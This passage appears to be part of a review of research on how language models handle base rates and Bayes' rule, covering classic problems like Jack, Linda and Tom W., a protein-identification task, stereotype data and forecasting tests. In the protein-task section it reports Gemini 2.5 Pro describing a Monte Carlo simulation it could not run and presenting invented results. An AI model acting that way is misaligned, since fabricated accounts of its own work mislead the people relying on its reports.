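A bigger problem is that many of the questions don't include the information needed to apply Bayes' rule. In one, most residents of a city cycle and only a small percentage drive, and people often assume that drivers care more about the environment and health, while cyclists care more about comfort. The question is whether a resident who cares a great deal about the environment is more likely to drive or cycle. The answer key gives "cycle", which is sensible but doesn't follow from the information provided. If 90% of residents cycle and 10% drive, "cycle" is correct unless such concern is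 more than nine times as common among drivers as among cyclists, and the question doesn't include how common it is in either group.

Most models chose the correct answer, but often by ignoring the stated assumption and relying on the stereotype that cyclists care more about the environment. Because the stereotype and the base rate both favored that answer, choosing it was no evidence that the model had used the base rate.

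The scoring also counted some reasonable answers as failures. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 explain its reasoning, an author trained in psychology judged that 15% of its responses to the base-rate questions contained correct reasoning and a wrong answer. This happened mainly because GPT-4 answered that more information was needed to choose, which is reasonable when a question says "most" and gives no numbers. ReHeAT shows that the models of 2023 did much worse with stories than with formulas, but it can't separate the effect of base-rate neglect from that of the missing numbers.

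### Jack is not Linda

*Behavioral Economics of AI* tested twelve models on sixteen classic questions, a hundred times each. The models came from four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama), each represented by a large recent model (from 2023 or 2024), a smaller one of the same generation and an older one.

On the ten questions about beliefs, the large recent models were about 41 percentage points more likely than the older models to give an answer the researchers classed as rational, and about 24 points more likely than the smaller ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

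Only one of the ten problems, the lawyer-engineer problem about Jack, concerns base rates. An earlier section wrongly identifies it as the Linda problem, which is a separate item labeled "conjunction fallacy". On the Jack problem, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave rational answers in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus gave no rational answers; ten of its answers matched the usual human mistake, and the researchers classed the rest as "other".

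These scores are hard to interpret because the problem states the base rate but not how strongly the description points to engineering. The researchers count an answer as rational if someone with rational beliefs would give it, and more than one answer about Jack meets that standard. A model that gives Jack a 30% chance of being an engineer when there are 30 engineers and a 70% chance when there are 70 passes the odds-ratio test, as does one that gives 50% and 84%, or 80% and 96%. The first model's answers just repeat the base rate, so a model can get a perfect score on this item while ignoring the description of Jack.

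The prompt also contained both versions of the problem, with an instruction to treat them separately. Placing two identical descriptions side by side makes the relevance of the base rate obvious, because nothing else differs. Kahneman and Tversky gave each participant only one version.

The Linda problem relies on the rule that Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which holds whatever proportion of women work in banks. A judge can therefore answer it correctly while badly neglecting base rates. Suppose that 1% of women who fit the description are bank tellers. Someone who gives a 40% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 25% chance that she is a feminist bank teller has obeyed the rule, but both estimates are far too high. Estimates of 1% for bank teller and 2% for feminist bank teller would break the rule but be much closer to the truth.

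Kahneman and Tversky traced both base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy to judging by resemblance, which is probably why people confuse the two errors. But Claude 3 Opus answered the Linda problem, which tests for the conjunction fallacy, correctly in all 100 runs and the Jack problem, which tests for base-rate neglect, correctly in none, so a model's score on one does not reliably predict its score on the other.

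### Coherence in GPT-5

The same distinction applies to *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), which compared 553 Americans with GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in August 2025. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, the participants had judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states. The researchers had GPT-5 answer the same 78 questions once for each participant, as someone of that person's age, sex, education and home state. GPT-5 produced 43,134 estimates in total.

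People rated a combination of results, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more probable than one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. In 37% of the human errors, people rated the combination above both of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did. GPT-5's probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by an average of 25 percentage points.

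Part of this advantage may come from the procedure. The conversation included GPT-5's seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. So when GPT-5 estimated Trump's chances in Ohio, its estimate for Biden was often still in the conversation. Filbry and colleagues found with other models that answers agree much better when the earlier ones are included.

These comparisons check whether probabilities fit together, and none of them measures base-rate use. A forecaster who gave Biden a 90% chance in Montana and Trump 10% would pass the test on totals. The study shows that GPT-5 is far more coherent than people, though it still broke the simplest rule about combinations nearly one time in five.

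### Comparison with an exact answer

The best evidence on fully specified problems comes from the October 2026 study by Filbry and colleagues, who compared models with a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. In their main task, a model has to identify a fictional protein. The prompt lists eight classes of protein, with a prior probability for each, and gives the distribution of every measurement for every class. At each step, the model sees the results so far, gives a probability for each class, and chooses the next experiment, up to a maximum of six. The researchers created five versions of this problem and made each class the true answer once in each version, so every model played 40 games.

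They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

divergence = sum over classes of [correct probability × log(correct probability ÷ model's probability)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible, which is a serious mistake in research because it amounts to discarding the hypothesis too early.

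They first tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families with reasoning switched off, so the models had to write down their probabilities immediately. All of them diverged considerably from the correct answers after only a few experiments, and their errors also led them to choose poorly what to test next. By the end, the models' probability for the true class averaged at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The better models often identified the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than chance.

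A smaller example shows the kind of error involved. Four proteins are equally probable at the start, and a measurement of −1.4657 rules out two of them almost completely. The measurement is about 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, so the correct probabilities are 96.7% and 3.3%. Without reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%. Its odds were 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1, which corresponds to an evidence weight of about 0.17. This error is extreme conservatism and can't be base-rate neglect, since the priors are equal.

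With reasoning switched on, the same model gave 96.7% and 3.3%. It wrote out the prior, calculated how probable the measurement was for each protein, multiplied, and checked that the results added up to 100%. In the full task, the three models that could reason had a divergence close to zero however many results they had been given, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian agent throughout. Its remaining mistakes came from arithmetic errors or from running out of space before finishing. The models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of words.

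Reasoning wasn't enough in a harder version of the task, where the measurements depend on one another in ways that make the integral impossible to solve exactly. The practical method is Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability from a large number of random samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2025, identified this method without a hint. It couldn't run a simulation, but it described one anyway and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that were still quite probable. When they let it write and run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation.

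| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

Not all reasoning models invent simulation results. Gemma 4 31B wrote that it could not run code and immediately used an approximation. But in the first column, the model described a sound method and gave worthless numbers, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting a model's description of its own method.

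Filbry and colleagues also used the game of Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. There are no external probabilities to compare with, so they checked whether the model's probabilities followed from its own estimates of how well each animal fitted each reply. Without reasoning, the weaker models ended with almost no success. Reasoning improved all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This comparison doesn't test base rates either, because it treats every animal on the model's current list as equally probable beforehand, although a player is surely more likely to have chosen a dog than an axolotl.

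The worked protein examples have the same limitation, since they all start from equal priors. Still, the models treated the prior as an explicit term in the calculation, and there is no obvious reason why a prior of 1% would be harder to handle than one of 25%. Most of the models in the study were also of moderate size, and the strongest public systems at the end of 2026 are much more capable. A reasoning model with a code tool can now routinely solve problems like the mammography one.

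### When the model's own knowledge is the prior

Scientific problems rarely come with stated priors. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose experiments in seven real datasets, on problems such as improving a protein or finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. The models received some background and then the results of each batch of experiments. Their prior was what they already knew about chemistry, and the prompt stated no likelihoods.

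The researchers had a second language model read the first model's reasoning and estimate the probability that the first model gave to each option (such as a particular ligand) being part of the best candidate. They also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and the two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of .76.

To test whether the models updated properly, the researchers used the fact that a Bayesian's current belief doesn't predict which way it will move next. If results were expected to lower a probability, it should already have been lower. A judge who goes to 95% when the evidence supports only 80% will, on average, have to come down later. So when high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the judge is overreacting to new data. The researchers corrected this test for noise in the measured beliefs, which would otherwise make even a perfect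 Bayesian appear to overreact.

All the models overreacted on every dataset where Akke and colleagues could measure overreaction. The models' estimates moved most after the first results, and later updates were better calibrated. The researchers think the data overwrote most of the prior belief in the first step.

That may be partly base-rate neglect, but there are two other possible explanations. The models also overreacted when the researchers removed all the chemistry and presented the options as meaningless categories. They had no chemical knowledge to neglect in that condition, so they more likely gave the new data too much weight. The models' initial beliefs may also have been too confident, in which case dropping them quickly would produce the same pattern and could even be an improvement. The models' chemical knowledge was worth only about one extra batch of data on average, with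 a margin of error that included zero.

Models that reason can reproduce Bayes' rule almost exactly when the prompt gives them the prior and the likelihoods, but frontier models consistently depart from it in the protein task, where they have to supply both themselves.

### What a stated base rate leaves out

The mammography problem gives the reader most of what is needed to estimate the probability. It states a base rate of 1% and gives the accuracy of the test as two percentages. The base rate is for women who attend screening, so the reader doesn't have to choose a reference class. The rate for women referred to a clinic with a lump would be much higher. In Talboy and Fuller's tests, chatbots tended to use formulas if the prompt contained figures and to make typical human errors if it didn't.

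Someone who describes a quiet, bookish student and asks what he studies gives neither the base rates nor the strength of the evidence. The model has to identify the sizes of the fields as relevant, recall them, and estimate how much more often the description fits students in one field than another. A model can fail at any of these steps and still score 100% on problems that state every number. Li and Rui found a failure of this kind in GPT-4o, which used much larger priors inside a calculation than it gave when asked directly.

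A code tool also cannot correct a wrong base rate. A model that recalled a base rate of 10% instead of 1% for the mammography problem would answer 48%, about six times the correct figure, even if it ran the calculation in Python.

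## Descriptions of people and their occupations

In July and August 2024, Li and Rui gave several language models a close variant of the Tom W. problem, and the models answered much as the students in Kahneman and Tversky's study had. When a description fitted a stereotype, the models' probabilities depended mainly on how closely the person resembled a typical member of each group and very little on the group's size, even when the prompt stated the base rate. Yet the same models did well on textbook problems about base rates.

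The study gave the models less information in each successive test. One set of problems stated both the base rate and the strength of the evidence. The Jason test stated only the base rate, and the Adam test stated neither, so the models had to supply both.

### Problems with every number supplied

Li and Rui gave fifteen models sixteen probability problems, each at least 100 times. One problem kept the numbers from the taxicab problem but described a witness who reports that an attacker was at least 185 cm tall, so the correct answer is still 41%. The five strongest models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answered correctly 96% of the time on average. Small and outdated models did so 11% of the time, and fewer than 35% of people had solved the original taxicab problem.

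Another problem tested whether models chose the right reference class. It gave the share of tall people in the city (15%) and in the neighbourhood where the attack happened (20%), and included no witness. The strongest models chose the neighbourhood figure 94% of the time, while fewer than 40% of people did. The models were right only 75% of the time on a version in which tall and short people were equally common in the population but only 15% of such attackers were tall. A model that used the population figure as its base rate would have answered 80% instead of the correct 41%, which may explain some of the errors.

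The strongest models' lowest score, 39%, came from a problem with a mistake in its answer key. In this version, a second witness, who is right 70% of the time, reports that the attacker was shorter than 185 cm. Li and Rui give the correct answer as 41%, the same as with one witness. But if the two witnesses err independently, the second report should lower the probability to 23%. The answers marked correct therefore ignored the second witness, so this score isn't evidence that the models reasoned badly.

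### Jason and the stated base rate

In the Jason test, either 25 or 75 of 100 professors are computer scientists and the rest work in the humanities. Li and Rui wrote three descriptions of Jason. In one, which nearly copies the uninformative 1973 description of Dick, he is thirty, married, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. In another, he is a careful, conservative father of five who enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles and dislikes drawing and writing. In the third, he is a creative, emotional man who likes travel and reading and is not very technical.

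The odds that Jason is a computer scientist should be 9 times as high when there are 75 computer scientists as when there are 25, whatever the description. The table gives the average probability at the lower and the higher base rate, with the ratio of the odds in brackets. Each average for a model comes from 300 answers.

| Judge | Uninformative | Computer science stereotype | Humanities stereotype |
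|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25%, 75% (9.0) | 74%, 78% (1.3) | 24%, 24% (1.0) |
| GPT-4 | 25%, 75% (9.0) | 79%, 82% (1.2) | 20%, 21% (1.0) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25%, 75% (8.9) | 65%, 76% (1.7) | 17%, 21% (1.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27%, 71% (6.4) | 76%, 89% (2.6) | 20%, 24% (1.3) |
| Mistral Large | 50%, 75% (3.0) | 77%, 84% (1.6) | 30%, 30% (1.0) |
| Llama 3 70B | 25%, 75% (9.0) | 83%, 88% (1.5) | 13%, 20% (1.6) |
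| People (correct ratio 5.4) | 43%, 63% (2.3) | 67%, 81% (2.0) | 19%, 32% (2.0) |

With the uninformative description, four of the six models gave estimates at or very close to 9%. This is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks, because a model can give this answer by repeating the percentage in the prompt. The description also closely resembles that of Dick in the original experiment, so the models may have learned the right answer from accounts of that experiment.

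With either stereotype, the ratio fell to between 1 and 2.6. GPT-4o gave the puzzle-loving Jason a 74% chance of being a computer scientist when 25% of the professors were, and 78% when 75% were. The first answer is correct only if the description has a likelihood ratio of 8.5, and the second only if it is 1.2. The description is the same in both cases, so at least one answer is wrong, however strongly coding and puzzles suggest computer science.

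The row for people comes from the 1973 paper and later replications, which used base rates of 30% and 70%, so its ratios are not on the same scale as the models', but prior weights are easier to compare. People's answers imply a prior weight of about 0.5 for uninformative descriptions and 0.4 for stereotyped ones. The models' weights for stereotyped descriptions ranged from 0 to 0.43, and all but one were below 0.25. The comparison is rough because the descriptions were different, but it suggests these models used the base rate better than people when the description was uninformative and worse when it fitted a stereotype.

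The most telling result in the 1973 study was that people ignored the base rate when given an uninformative description, and most of the models didn't do this. They seem to have either repeated the base rate or relied on the description, and to have done little to combine the two. Li and Rui found the same pattern when they had models complete the sentence "Jason is one of the", so the pattern doesn't depend on asking for a number.

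### Adam and the missing base rate

Li and Rui gave language models a description of Adam, a quiet, intelligent boy who enjoys puzzles, is curious about nature and plants, and loves animals. They said he was a graduate student in the United States in 2021 and asked how probable it was that he was studying agricultural and veterinary science, computer science or business administration, without giving enrolment figures. In separate conversations, they asked the models what percentage of graduate students were in each field and how similar Adam was to a typical student in that field.

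Across the five models in this test, the probabilities correlated at .90 to .98 with the similarity ratings and at −.88 to −.95 with the models' own base rates. Li and Rui wrote the sketch to fit the smallest field, which accounts for some of the negative correlation. The numbers themselves are more informative than the correlations. These are GPT-4o's averages when the prompt listed all three fields.

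| Field | Prior | Similarity (0 to 1) | Probability for Adam | Likelihood ratio this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 4% | 0.90 | 62% | 39 |
| Computer science | 13% | 0.58 | 24% | 2.1 |
| Business administration | 20% | 0.26 | 9% | 0.4 |

For agriculture, the prior odds are 4 to 96. An answer of 62% means odds of 62 to 38, which are 39 times as high. That answer is correct only if the sketch is 39 times as probable for an agriculture student as for other students.

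When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o for the likelihoods, it gave the sketch a probability of 75% if Adam studied agriculture and 74% if he studied something else. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.01, and the posterior should be about 4%, almost the same as the prior. By this standard, an answer of 62% is about fifteen times too high.

But the standard is a poor one. The likelihoods for the three fields contradict each other, and the questions used to get them were confusing. Li and Rui asked for the probability that the sketch "was about Adam" if he was in agriculture, for example, rather than how probable such a sketch would be for an agriculture student. When they asked the same thing supposing that he was in a different field, GPT-4o's answers hardly changed. It gave 75% and 74% for agriculture, 39% and 38% for computer science, and 14% and 13% for business. GPT-4o seems to have rated how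 well the sketch fitted the named field both times, as if the word "different" were not there.

A love of plants and animals is surely more typical of agriculture and veterinary students than of other students, so the right answer is well above 4%. If the sketch fits 60% of them and 5% of other students, the likelihood ratio is 12 and the answer is 33%. For the answer to be 62%, the sketch would have to fit only about 1.5% of other students. That seems too low, since they include students of biology, ecology and medicine.

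The totals of the models' probabilities are better evidence of neglect in the same data, and they don't depend on the stated likelihoods. GPT-4o's three probabilities add up to 95%, which leaves 5% for all other graduate subjects combined, down from 63% before it read the sketch. The averages for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo add up to 107%, 109% and 115%, which is impossible if Adam was taking only one degree. The prompt mentioned that there were other fields. The models' answers look much more like ratings of fit than like probabilities. Ratings of fit don't have to add up to 100%, since a person can resemble the typical student in several subjects.

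The list of fields also affected the answers. GPT-4 Turbo gave Adam a 30% chance of studying computer science when the prompt mentioned no other field, and 58% when it listed computer science with business. Its estimate of the share of students in computer science rose too, from 9% to 17%, but that explains only part of the change. The comparison with business probably also made computer science seem a better match for Adam's description.

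### Changing the wording

Changing one word of the prompt was enough to correct GPT-4o's answers about Jason. The original instruction was to "indicate your probability" that he was a computer scientist. Li and Rui tried three small variations, which led GPT-4o to work through Bayes' rule step by step. The first two columns of numbers are for the Jason who enjoys coding.

| Request | Base rate 25% | Base rate 75% | Odds ratio, computer science stereotype | Odds ratio, humanities stereotype |
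|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicate your probability | 74% | 78% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Compute your probability | 67% | 95% | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Indicate your posterior probability | 66% | 95% | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Indicate your posterior | 66% | 95% | 9.5 | 10.8 |

After the change from "indicate" to "compute", both answers about the Jason who codes imply a likelihood ratio of about 6. So GPT-4o could estimate the strength of a description and combine it with a stated base rate, but did so only when the wording suggested a calculation. People are unlikely to use the word "posterior" when they ask a chatbot an ordinary question about a person.

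Errors on the Adam test were harder to correct. Li and Rui tried four prompts, each more explicit than the last. The table gives GPT-4o's average answers when the prompt listed all three fields.

| Request | Agriculture | Computer science | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probability (original) | 62% | 24% | 9% |
| Estimate the posterior conditional probability | 65% | 25% | 8% |
| Compute the posterior conditional probability | 68% | 31% | 11% |
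| Compute it using Bayes' rule | 59% | 32% | 11% |
| Judge the prior and both likelihoods first, then use Bayes' rule | 39% | 30% | 9% |

The word "compute", which had worked for Jason, made no useful difference. When the prompt named Bayes' rule, GPT-4o mentioned the rule but still judged by resemblance. Only the last prompt made it carry out the calculation. Its answers then varied so much between runs that one version of the question needed 1,360 runs to give a stable average, compared with 150 for most of the original questions.

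The answer of 39% is lower but still hard to defend, because GPT-4o used inflated priors of 10% to 30% in the calculation. With a prior of 20%, an answer of 39% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.6. Applying the same ratio to the 4% prior that GPT-4o gave when asked separately produces an answer of 10%. The Jason prompt included the base rate, so the model only had to do the calculation. For Adam, the model also had to recall the base rate correctly when the prompt contained a description that made the field seem likely.

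Li and Rui have a conjecture about how training produces this behaviour, which belongs with the evidence on causes.

### Newer models

The Jason test is good evidence of base-rate neglect in 2024 models, because the strength of the description cancels out. But it is narrow, since only two of its three descriptions fit a stereotype. The Adam test is also narrow, with a single description and three fields. Developers have since replaced the models Li and Rui studied, mostly with models that reason before they answer. No published study seems to have repeated either test on models from 2025 or 2026.

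The closest evidence comes from research on digital twins, language models meant to answer as a particular person would. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans how likely it was that Jack, the engineer-like man from the original lawyer-engineer study, was an engineer. The average answer was 52% when the group had 30 engineers and 68% when it had 70. Toubia and colleagues count this as a failure to replicate the 1973 result, in which the base rate made almost no difference. The increase is still smaller than Bayes' rule requires, since an answer of 52% should have risen to 86%.

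The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each participant's answers to hundreds of other questions and had it predict what that person would say about Jack. The predictions also changed with the base rate.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used the same participants and six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. All six gave Jack a lower probability of being an engineer when there were 30 engineers than when there were 70. Two older DeepSeek models and Qwen 2.5 Max often just returned the stated base rate. These models neglected the description, since 30% is almost certainly too low for a man who spends his free time on carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

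These results rule out complete neglect on the Jack problem, but not partial neglect. They are also a poor guide to how the models would handle a new description, because Jack is very well known in psychology and the models were imitating people rather than giving their own estimates. A current reasoning model would probably pass the Jason test, since Filbry and colleagues found that such models set up Bayes' rule correctly when the prompt contains the numbers. Its performance on the Adam test is much less certain, because reasoning at length doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how many students are in a field or how many of them love animals.

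### Doctors, nurses and pilots

Vitali and Banaji reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their hospital problem about a doctor and a nurse, Claude gave a median prior probability of about 67% that the man was the doctor, and GPT-4o gave about 73%. When the prompt added that one of the two people had performed surgery, the models gave a probability close to 100% that this person was the doctor. In a second problem, about a pilot and a flight attendant, they gave a probability close to 100% that the person who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot. The models' answers were close to what Bayes' rule implies from their own estimates.

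This doesn't contradict the Jason result, because the evidence in both problems is so strong that the prior hardly matters. In the pilot problem, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite. If a model matches Bayes' rule here, that shows it can recognize conclusive evidence. A fair test of whether it uses base rates needs weaker evidence, such as the fact that the person works night shifts.

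The priors are more informative, and both look too low. In the United States, roughly 60% of doctors are men and 88% of nurses are women. If a doctor and a nurse are chosen at random, the probability that the doctor is a man and the nurse is a woman is 0.60 × 0.88, or 0.528, and the probability of the reverse is 0.40 × 0.12, or 0.048. If the two are of different sexes, the probability that the man is the doctor is therefore about 92%. The models may have been reluctant to rely on sex, or may have considered only the share of doctors who are men, which would give an answer near 60%.

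In the pilot problem, as in the hospital one, asking for the likelihoods first changed the probabilities both models gave. This time, the order didn't affect people's answers.

Vitali and Banaji were mainly interested in what they call Bayesian hypocrisy. After the pilot problem, the models read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a "Person X" who believed the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this belief for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every measure and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were between 3 and 4. In a separate experiment with pretend money, Claude gave nothing to Person X and 15 cents to someone who thought the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents, respectively.

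Vitali and Banaji argue that the models condemned Person X for the same reasoning the models had just used. That charge is weak in the surgery case, because the models had estimated in the hospital problem that no nurses perform surgery. By that estimate, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are certainly both doctors, so calling Person X's belief inaccurate is consistent with the models' own answers.

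The charge is stronger for other jobs. The models also judged Person X harshly for thinking that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done the same, and for similar beliefs about firefighters and construction workers. Many people who carve a pig are not butchers, so the share of butchers who are men is relevant. People judged Person X less harshly about these jobs than about doctors, but the models did not. A model may therefore use a base rate about men and women when it gives a probability but reject it when someone else states the conclusion. Whether it neglects a base rate could depend on how sensitive the subject is as well as on how the question is worded.

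### Who does which job

To judge a person's likely occupation from a description, a model needs accurate estimates of both the size of the occupation and how common each trait is among the people who do the job. If it estimates that nearly all engineers like puzzles and hardly anyone else does, it will give a puzzle-lover too high a probability of being an engineer, even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

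Most of the evidence concerns sex, because employment statistics record it but don't record people's interests. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the personas that models invented for 41 occupations with US labour statistics. Women were somewhat overrepresented on average, most of all among engineers, software developers, authors and biologists. They were overrepresented by less among nurses and childcare workers, because their real shares are already high. Men were most overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. The distortions by race were larger and more systematic than those by sex. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) analysed stories about workers in 106 occupations and found that women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5.

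The models exaggerated the real gender differences for nurses and electricians but erred in the opposite direction for engineers, most of whom are men. A simple tendency to exaggerate stereotypes doesn't explain both results.

The characters a model invents can differ from its estimates of frequencies. A model that estimates that 88% of nurses are women will still make every nurse a woman if it always writes about the most typical nurse. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of this uniformity in political affiliation when they asked four models to write profiles of people, with details such as religion and occupation. When the prompts gave only a man's name, GPT-4o mini made 99.8% of 500 men liberals. When the prompts called the person a baby boomer, Llama 3.1 70B made every one a conservative.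 Either model would be unlikely to give those figures if asked what percentage of the group was liberal or conservative.

*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) measures exaggeration more directly, though for political parties rather than occupations. It compares the average position a model predicts for a group with the group's real average, and checks whether the error is in the direction that separates the group from its rivals. A version for occupations would ask models what percentage of nurses are women and what percentage of engineers are men. If a model answered 97% and 95% when the true figures were 88% and 84%, its estimates would be exaggerated as well as its stories.

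*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines only stories about workers in 15 occupations, which range from mostly male to mostly female. It compares the sex that models assign to these fictional workers with 2025 labour statistics and with the models' fine-tuning examples, which could help show where such distortions come from.

The comparisons with labour statistics cover the makeup of each occupation, such as the share of workers who are women. The Tom W. problem also depends on each occupation's size, which a model could misjudge even if it is right about the makeup, or vice versa.

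### Material for a larger test

The shortage of descriptions is easy to remedy. In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues present a database of 109,098 short problems in the style of the lawyer-engineer study. Each problem combines two groups with one adjective, and the database covers every pair of 58 groups with each of 66 adjectives. A typical problem states that a study includes 995 politicians and 5 nurses and that "Person L" is kind, then asks which group the person is more likely to belong to.

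GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B rated from 0 to 100 how well an adjective described the typical member of a group, and 20 ratings were averaged. The strength of a stereotype is the logarithm of the ratio of one group's rating to the other's. In a check with 50 people, GPT-4's ratings correlated at .88 with the average human rating and were about as good as the average of four or five people. Stereotype strength also predicted the choices of another 151 people who solved problems from the database.

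Beucler and colleagues found that the items used in earlier research varied in strength far more than psychologists had assumed. In the weakest of the 88 items they examined, the question is whether a helpful person is a consultant or an aerobics instructor, and the adjective favours neither. In the strongest, the question is whether a loud person is a high school coach or a librarian, and the ratings for the two occupations differ by a factor of about 9. If that factor were a true likelihood ratio and there were 5 coaches and 995 librarians, the chance that the person was a coach would be only about 4%.

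The ratio of two ratings probably isn't a true likelihood ratio. The ratings are judgments of typicality, and the prompt told the models to reproduce common stereotypes "even when they are negative or unfounded". They describe what people believe about librarians, not how many librarians are loud. The database therefore can't supply the correct answer to each problem, but the odds-ratio test doesn't need one. A regression could also estimate the prior weight without bias if the base rates varied independently of the adjectives, as they did in the experiment with 151 people. Using the database would replace the two stereotyped descriptions of Jason with thousands.

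Beucler and colleagues designed the database for research on people, and its problems state the base rate. A researcher could repeat the Adam test on a larger scale by leaving out the base rates and using the ratings to find pairs of occupations that an adjective fits equally well but that differ greatly in how many people work in them.

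## Forecasts of real events

Researchers can compare a model's forecasts of public events with what happens. If a model estimates the probability that two countries will sign a treaty by June, researchers can find out in July whether they did. They can't check a model's estimate of the probability that a loud stranger is a librarian, because nobody knows what share of librarians are loud.

A forecasting question has much the same structure as the Tom W. task. Its wording and the news about it correspond to the personality sketch, and the frequency of similar events is the base rate. For example, the French football league has 18 clubs, so a club picked at random has about a 6% chance of winning it. A forecaster who relied only on news stories about a new striker and a run of good results at Nice could give the club a far higher chance.

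Enrolment figures show how many students study law, but a forecaster has to choose a reference class, which makes finding a base rate harder. For Nice, the class could be all clubs, clubs with similar budgets, or clubs that finished in the same position last season, and each gives a different base rate. A single result also reveals little about whether a probability was right, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so researchers score many forecasts together.

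### The score for knowing only the base rate

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a share b of the questions resolve yes and a forecaster gives every question the same probability f. The score is then

b(1 − f)² + (1 − b)f² = b(1 − b) + (f − b)²

The last term disappears when f equals b. If 15% of questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 15% every time, without reading the questions, scores 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A model that scores 0.16 on these questions has done better than the constant 50% forecast but worse than the constant 15% forecast.

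Nobody knows beforehand exactly what share of the questions will resolve yes, but a small error in estimating it raises the Brier score only slightly. If 15% resolve yes, always answering 15% scores 0.1275, and always answering 25% scores 0.1375. The best constant forecast scores 0.24 if 40% resolve yes, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

### Small models and retrieved news

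In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested small open-weight models on 500 questions from ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting benchmark. The questions came from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and 15% had resolved yes. In the runs with news, the model wrote search queries, retrieved up to 20 articles from the 60 days before the forecast date, and kept and summarized the most relevant ones. It then made five forecasts, and the system took the median.

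The last column of the table is the score a forecaster would get by giving the system's average forecast to every question.

| System | Average forecast | Brier score | Score of a constant forecast at that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.160 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news, cautious version | 39% | 0.184 | 0.185 |
| Hermes 3 8B, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.200 |
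| Hermes 3 8B, news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.236 |
| 15% for every question | 15% | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Every system did worse than the constant forecast of 15%, while market prices did far better, scoring 0.074. The systems had some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones: given one question that resolved yes and one that resolved no, they assigned the higher probability to the one that resolved yes 71% to 75% of the time. But the last two columns are nearly equal, so this ability barely improved their scores. The systems did worse than the baseline mostly because their forecasts were too high on average. Subtracting this average excess from every forecast would bring all five scores to between about 0.12 and 0.13.

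Adding news made Qwen's average forecast worse, raising it from 33% to 49% on the same questions. This is about the change expected if the model treated the coverage as evidence that doubled the odds of yes. Good evidence should raise some forecasts and lower others without changing a correct average. The average also rose with the number of articles, from 20% when the search found none to 46% when it found three to five. That comparison is weaker evidence, because events with more coverage may be more likely to happen. But when Lu and Zhang had Qwen forecast from one article at a time and took the median, its score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, which suggests that the quantity of news caused some of the error.

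Individual forecasts show the same tendency. Qwen gave Nice a 25% chance of winning the league and China a 15% chance of lifting its Bitcoin ban by the end of June. The market probability was 1% in both cases. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence.

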